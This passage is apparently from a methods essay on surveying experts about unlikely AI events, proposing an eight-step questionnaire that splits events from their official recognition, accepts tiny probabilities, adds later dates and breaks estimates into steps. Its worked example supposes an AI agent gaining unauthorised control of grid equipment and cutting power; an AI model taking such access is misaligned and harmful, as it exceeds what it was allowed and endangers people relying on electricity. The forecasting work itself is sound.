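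2. **Separate the event from its recognition.** Respondents estimate the chance of the event itself, and then the chance that an official report published by the end of 2032 will say that it happened. Only the second forecast is easy to score. Without the split, someone who doubts that investigators would ever agree looks the same as someone who doubts that AI could do it.
3. **Ask whether it could happen by that date.** The answers are "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The last one gives people who reject the question an alternative to typing 0% or 50%.
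4. **Accept small numbers.** People who answer yes can write a percentage with decimals or "1 in X", and the software shows the same answer in the other format. This reduces forced rounding and lets people catch a misplaced zero.
5. **Follow up very small answers.** Anyone whose probability is below 0.1% then sees "Is it closer to 1 in 10,000, one in a million or less than that?" People who said "no" at step 3 see "How likely is it that you are wrong about this?" By this point, the options can no longer affect the first answer.
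6. **Add other dates.** Respondents give the chance by 2040 and 2060, and the year by which it reaches 1%. This distinguishes "not yet" from "never".
7. **Ask about the steps.** What is the chance that an AI agent gains unauthorised control of grid equipment by 2030? If it does, what is the chance that it cuts off anyone's power? If it does that, what is the chance that the blackout is as large as the definition requires? A last question covers any other way in which the event could happen.
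8. **Show the two totals and invite a revision.** The software multiplies the steps, adds the other routes and shows the result next to the direct answer. It stores both.

A random half of the sample could also see a few common and rare reference events before step 4. Comparing the two halves would show how much these events change the answers.

Suppose a respondent would have typed 0% in the original box. In the new version, they say the event is possible and put it at 1 in 5,000. For the steps, they answer 4%, 25% and 5%, which multiply to 0.05%, and add 0.01% for other routes. The total of 0.06% is about 1 in 1,700, three times the direct answer. The original 0% could have stood for anything below 0.5%, while the new answers give a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,700. They also show which steps the respondent is relying on, so someone who knows more about electricity grids can challenge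 them.

A respondent might need ten minutes for all eight steps, while ESPAI's whole questionnaire takes about 15. In the cancer project, the researchers also tried asking the experts to choose between lotteries, and found this far too slow for thousands of probabilities. A large survey could use the first five steps for every milestone and keep the last three for one or two questions where a tenfold difference in the probability would change a decision.
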